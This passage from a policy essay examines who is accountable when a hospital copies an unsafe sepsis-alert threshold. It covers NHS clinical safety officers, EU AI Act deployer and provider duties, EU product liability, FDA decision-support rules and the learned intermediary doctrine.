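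Xie, Liu and Liu (2026) raise a similar concern about missing records in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, which discusses patients who bring a chatbot's advice to their doctor. They suggest checking whether a reviewer could tell which model and platform gave the advice, when, and from what data. A hospital's intermediary can routinely record all of this, but a patient at home almost certainly won't.

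Qualifications also matter because they let somebody outside the hospital impose consequences. An informaticist who is also a doctor or nurse has a licence that a professional board can take away. A prompt engineer or forward deployed engineer usually has no such licence. NCEES, which runs the licensing exams for engineers in the United States, dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 because so few people took it. If a vendor's engineer had chosen the 35, she would answer to her employer, which might prefer not to publicise the mistake.

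England's National Health Service has tried to put a qualified person in this position. Its standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 have required both the makers of health software and the organisations that install it to appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees efforts to identify and reduce the software's risks to patients. Under such a system, a clinician who could lose their licence would have had to consider what happens if the sepsis threshold is too high.

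Naming a person helps only if that person could have acted differently. An officer who signs off on a launch but can't delay it becomes another crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. A medical board may be better at judging how a doctor treated a patient than how she tested a threshold. Fest and colleagues recommend a code of conduct and quality control for the police's data professionals, but they also say that these employees can't carry the burden alone and that the organisation has to divide the duties explicitly. That seems right for hospitals too. Nobody appears to have compared how failures get explained with and without a named intermediary, so the case for having one rests on reasoning like this.

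### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on organisations. A provider is the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The hospital in the sepsis case is a deployer. Its informaticist is neither a provider nor a deployer, so the Act's duties affect him through the hospital.

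Most of the rules relevant to the sepsis case cover only "high-risk" systems and don't apply yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* made the delay law in July 2026.

| High-risk systems | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
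| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Software that detects sepsis is normally a medical device that needs an outside assessment, so the later date probably applies. Even after that date, a system already on the market stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A patient harmed in 2029 by a model that a private hospital installed in 2027 might therefore get no help from these rules.

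The Commission is still working on guidelines about which systems count as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reports that the draft interprets the test for regulated products broadly and covers more of them than businesses may have assumed. A hospital also can't avoid the rules by having someone check the output, because human involvement "has no effect" on the classification, according to the draft as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

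Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice when something is wrong, resist relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. The 2026 amendments did not change this article. For a sepsis model, it would be a good argument for a screen that shows how many confirmed cases had no alert.

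Deployers have their own duties, which the Commission sets out on its AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* page. The hospital would have to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them
- suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
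- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider.

If the manual said to test thresholds locally, copying the threshold of 35 broke the first of these duties. The second duty partly addresses the crumple-zone problem, because a hospital hasn't complied if it names the informaticist as overseer but gives him neither time nor power.

The amendments also relaxed a separate duty to train staff. Providers and deployers once had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support staff in learning about it, but they needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

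### When an intermediary's changes make the hospital a provider

Intermediaries regularly make the kinds of changes to AI systems that can turn a deployer into a provider under the AI Act. Providers have much heavier duties, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, an organisation becomes a provider when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

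Schnurr (2026) describes several hypothetical cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. In one, a company builds a recruiting tool by sending job descriptions and CVs to a general-purpose system with a carefully written prompt. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although it hasn't altered the model. In another, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings menu to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. This changes the system's risks without changing any code, and Schnurr finds it unclear whether the new setting counts as a substantial modification.

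| What happens | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|
| The informaticist changes the threshold in the vendor's settings menu | Unclear, but probably still the vendor if its original assessment foresaw such changes |
| The hospital gives a general-purpose model a prompt for a high-risk purpose | The hospital |
| A consultancy puts its own name on a vendor's high-risk system | The consultancy, unless a contract allocates the duties differently |
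| One vendor's update disturbs the alerts of another vendor's system | Each vendor for its own system, and nobody clearly for the combination |

Who is responsible for the sepsis threshold depends largely on the vendor's original assessment, which the informaticist may never have seen. A change isn't substantial if the vendor foresaw it in that assessment. A vendor that assessed every threshold from 5 to 40 probably remains the provider when a hospital chooses 35. If it assessed only 10 to 20, it could argue that the hospital has taken over its duties. As Schnurr notes, providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the original assessment, since its scope determines who has to pay for the next assessment.

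The last row of the table comes from a hospital example. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alert on the ward afterwards. The vendor of the first system releases an update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives scores it wasn't tested on, and its alerts may get worse although nobody has changed it. If a patient died as a result, the family couldn't point to a wrong setting, and neither system would have undergone a substantial modification.

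A hospital that becomes a provider can ask the original provider for help. Since the 2026 amendments, the original provider must share technical documentation and known failure modes, and give access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A model company could do this with a sentence in its terms. A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and assistance needed. The amendments added fines for breaking either rule.

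Some of this may change again before it applies to hospitals. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. That power covers Articles 14 and 25, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26.

### Compensation under EU law

The AI Act can lead to a fine, but it doesn't compensate the family. They may be able to get compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Claims over older products stay under the previous law, from 1985. The new directive expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. This is close to what Nissenbaum recommended for consumer software in 1996.

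The family would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the family has shown to be likely. The company can't reduce what it owes the family by showing that the hospital was also at fault, though it can try to recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards.

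A bad setting isn't necessarily a defect in the product, however. If the company had shipped the model with the alert set to 35, the family's claim would be fairly strong. Since the hospital chose the number, the family would have to argue that software is less safe than people are entitled to expect if it accepts such a setting without a warning. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer, so the uncertainty about thresholds under the AI Act affects compensation too. A consultant who only gave advice would be outside the directive, because it doesn't cover services as such.

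If the informaticist was simply careless, the family's claim against the hospital comes under national negligence law. The Commission had proposed a directive to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Under the directive, a family usually has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the harm, the defect and who was responsible, but the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A hospital that deleted its logs after seven months could have obeyed that rule and still have destroyed the record of the 22, the family's best evidence.

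### US rules on decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software only if it counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals doesn't count if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
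3. It supports a professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating illness.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026. In its 2022 guidance, the agency had expected exempt software to offer several options. Under the revised guidance, it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that makes a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The 2022 guidance listed a sepsis alarm as an example of a device, since staff may not have time to examine the reasoning behind it in an emergency.

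Under the fourth condition, if software explains its recommendations well enough for users to understand them, the FDA regulates it more lightly and relies on professionals to catch the errors. That is reasonable when a doctor can read and reject a recommendation, but it gives no protection when a threshold prevents the recommendation from appearing.

Outside the FDA's rules, a patient's family would usually sue for negligence. They would probably sue the hospital rather than the informaticist, because a hospital is generally liable for its employees' mistakes at work. Software companies can also be sued. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a doctor had wanted a patient's oxygen monitored continuously after surgery, but according to the claim, the hospital's ordering software turned this into a check at a scheduled time. The patient suffered brain damage. A lower court ruled for the company, but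 a federal appeals court revived the case. It is one of the closest precedents for the failures described here because the dispute was about a default setting that changed what the doctor meant to order.

Prosecutors have also acted when somebody deliberately corrupted a setting. In 2020 Practice Fusion, which sold patient-record software, agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. It admitted taking money from an opioid manufacturer in return for an alert designed to increase opioid prescriptions. Doctors who saw the alert could not tell that a drug company had paid for it.

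### The learned intermediary doctrine

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which American courts apply to prescription drugs, a manufacturer can fulfil its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. The doctrine took its name from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966). The intermediary is the doctor who prescribes the drug, not someone who configures software.

A claim under the doctrine usually goes like this:

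1. The patient says that the company failed to warn of a risk.
2. The company shows that it gave the doctor an adequate warning. If so, that claim against the company fails.
3. If the warning was inadequate, the patient generally still has to show that a better one would have changed the doctor's decision.
4. Whether the doctor used the warning properly is a matter for a malpractice claim against the doctor.

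The doctrine deals only with warnings. A company can still be liable if the product itself was defective.

Courts have made exceptions where no doctor was really deciding for the individual patient. In *Davis v. Wyeth* (1968), a man caught polio from a vaccine he received at a mass clinic, and the court held that the manufacturer had to make sure warnings reached the people being vaccinated. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court held that a company could not rely fully on the doctrine after advertising a contraceptive directly to women.

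Makers of medical AI would like to owe warnings to doctors rather than patients, as drug companies generally do, and there are real arguments for letting them. The company never meets the patient, while a doctor can weigh a risk score against an examination and the patient's history, then explain the result in plain words. A patient with a fever can't do much with a warning about a model's error rate. Companies might also withhold useful tools if they had to warn every patient whose record the software reads.

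The strongest objection is that a doctor may not be "learned" about a model in the way she is about a drug. She can read about a drug's side effects and knows which of her patients have weak kidneys. But she may not know the model's sepsis threshold, and she can't tell from a general warning that it "may miss cases" whether it has missed a particular one. A model can also change overnight with an update or a new setting, while a drug stays the same. And a threshold applies to every patient on the ward without anyone considering them individually, which makes it look more like the mass vaccination clinic than the prescription.

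The doctrine assumes that one person understands both the product and the patient. In the sepsis case, the informaticist understood the product, or should have, but had never met the patient. The nurse and the doctor knew the patient but didn't know the threshold. If a court accepted that warning the doctor was enough, the company would escape a claim that it failed to warn, and the doctor could argue that she had reasonably relied on a system the hospital told her to trust. The family might be left with only a claim that the hospital itself was careless.

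No US appellate court seems to have decided whether the doctrine covers an AI system of this kind. The most useful decision, *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), is about a surgical robot. A man suffered serious complications after a surgeon removed his prostate with Intuitive's da Vinci robot. It was the surgeon's first such unsupervised operation. The company argued that because it had warned the surgeon, it didn't have to warn the hospital. Washington State's Supreme Court disagreed and ordered a new trial. It reasoned that the hospital owned the robot and decided which surgeons could use it, and couldn't do that safely without knowing the risks.

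The decision binds courts in only one state, but its reasoning suits medical AI better than the original doctrine does. Under that reasoning, the warning about thresholds would go to the hospital, whose informaticist can act on it. In the sepsis case, the company told hospitals in its manual to test thresholds locally, so it might have a good defence, and the family's best claim would be against the hospital. The defence would be weaker if the company knew that its customers routinely copied each other's thresholds and had done nothing about it beyond printing that instruction.
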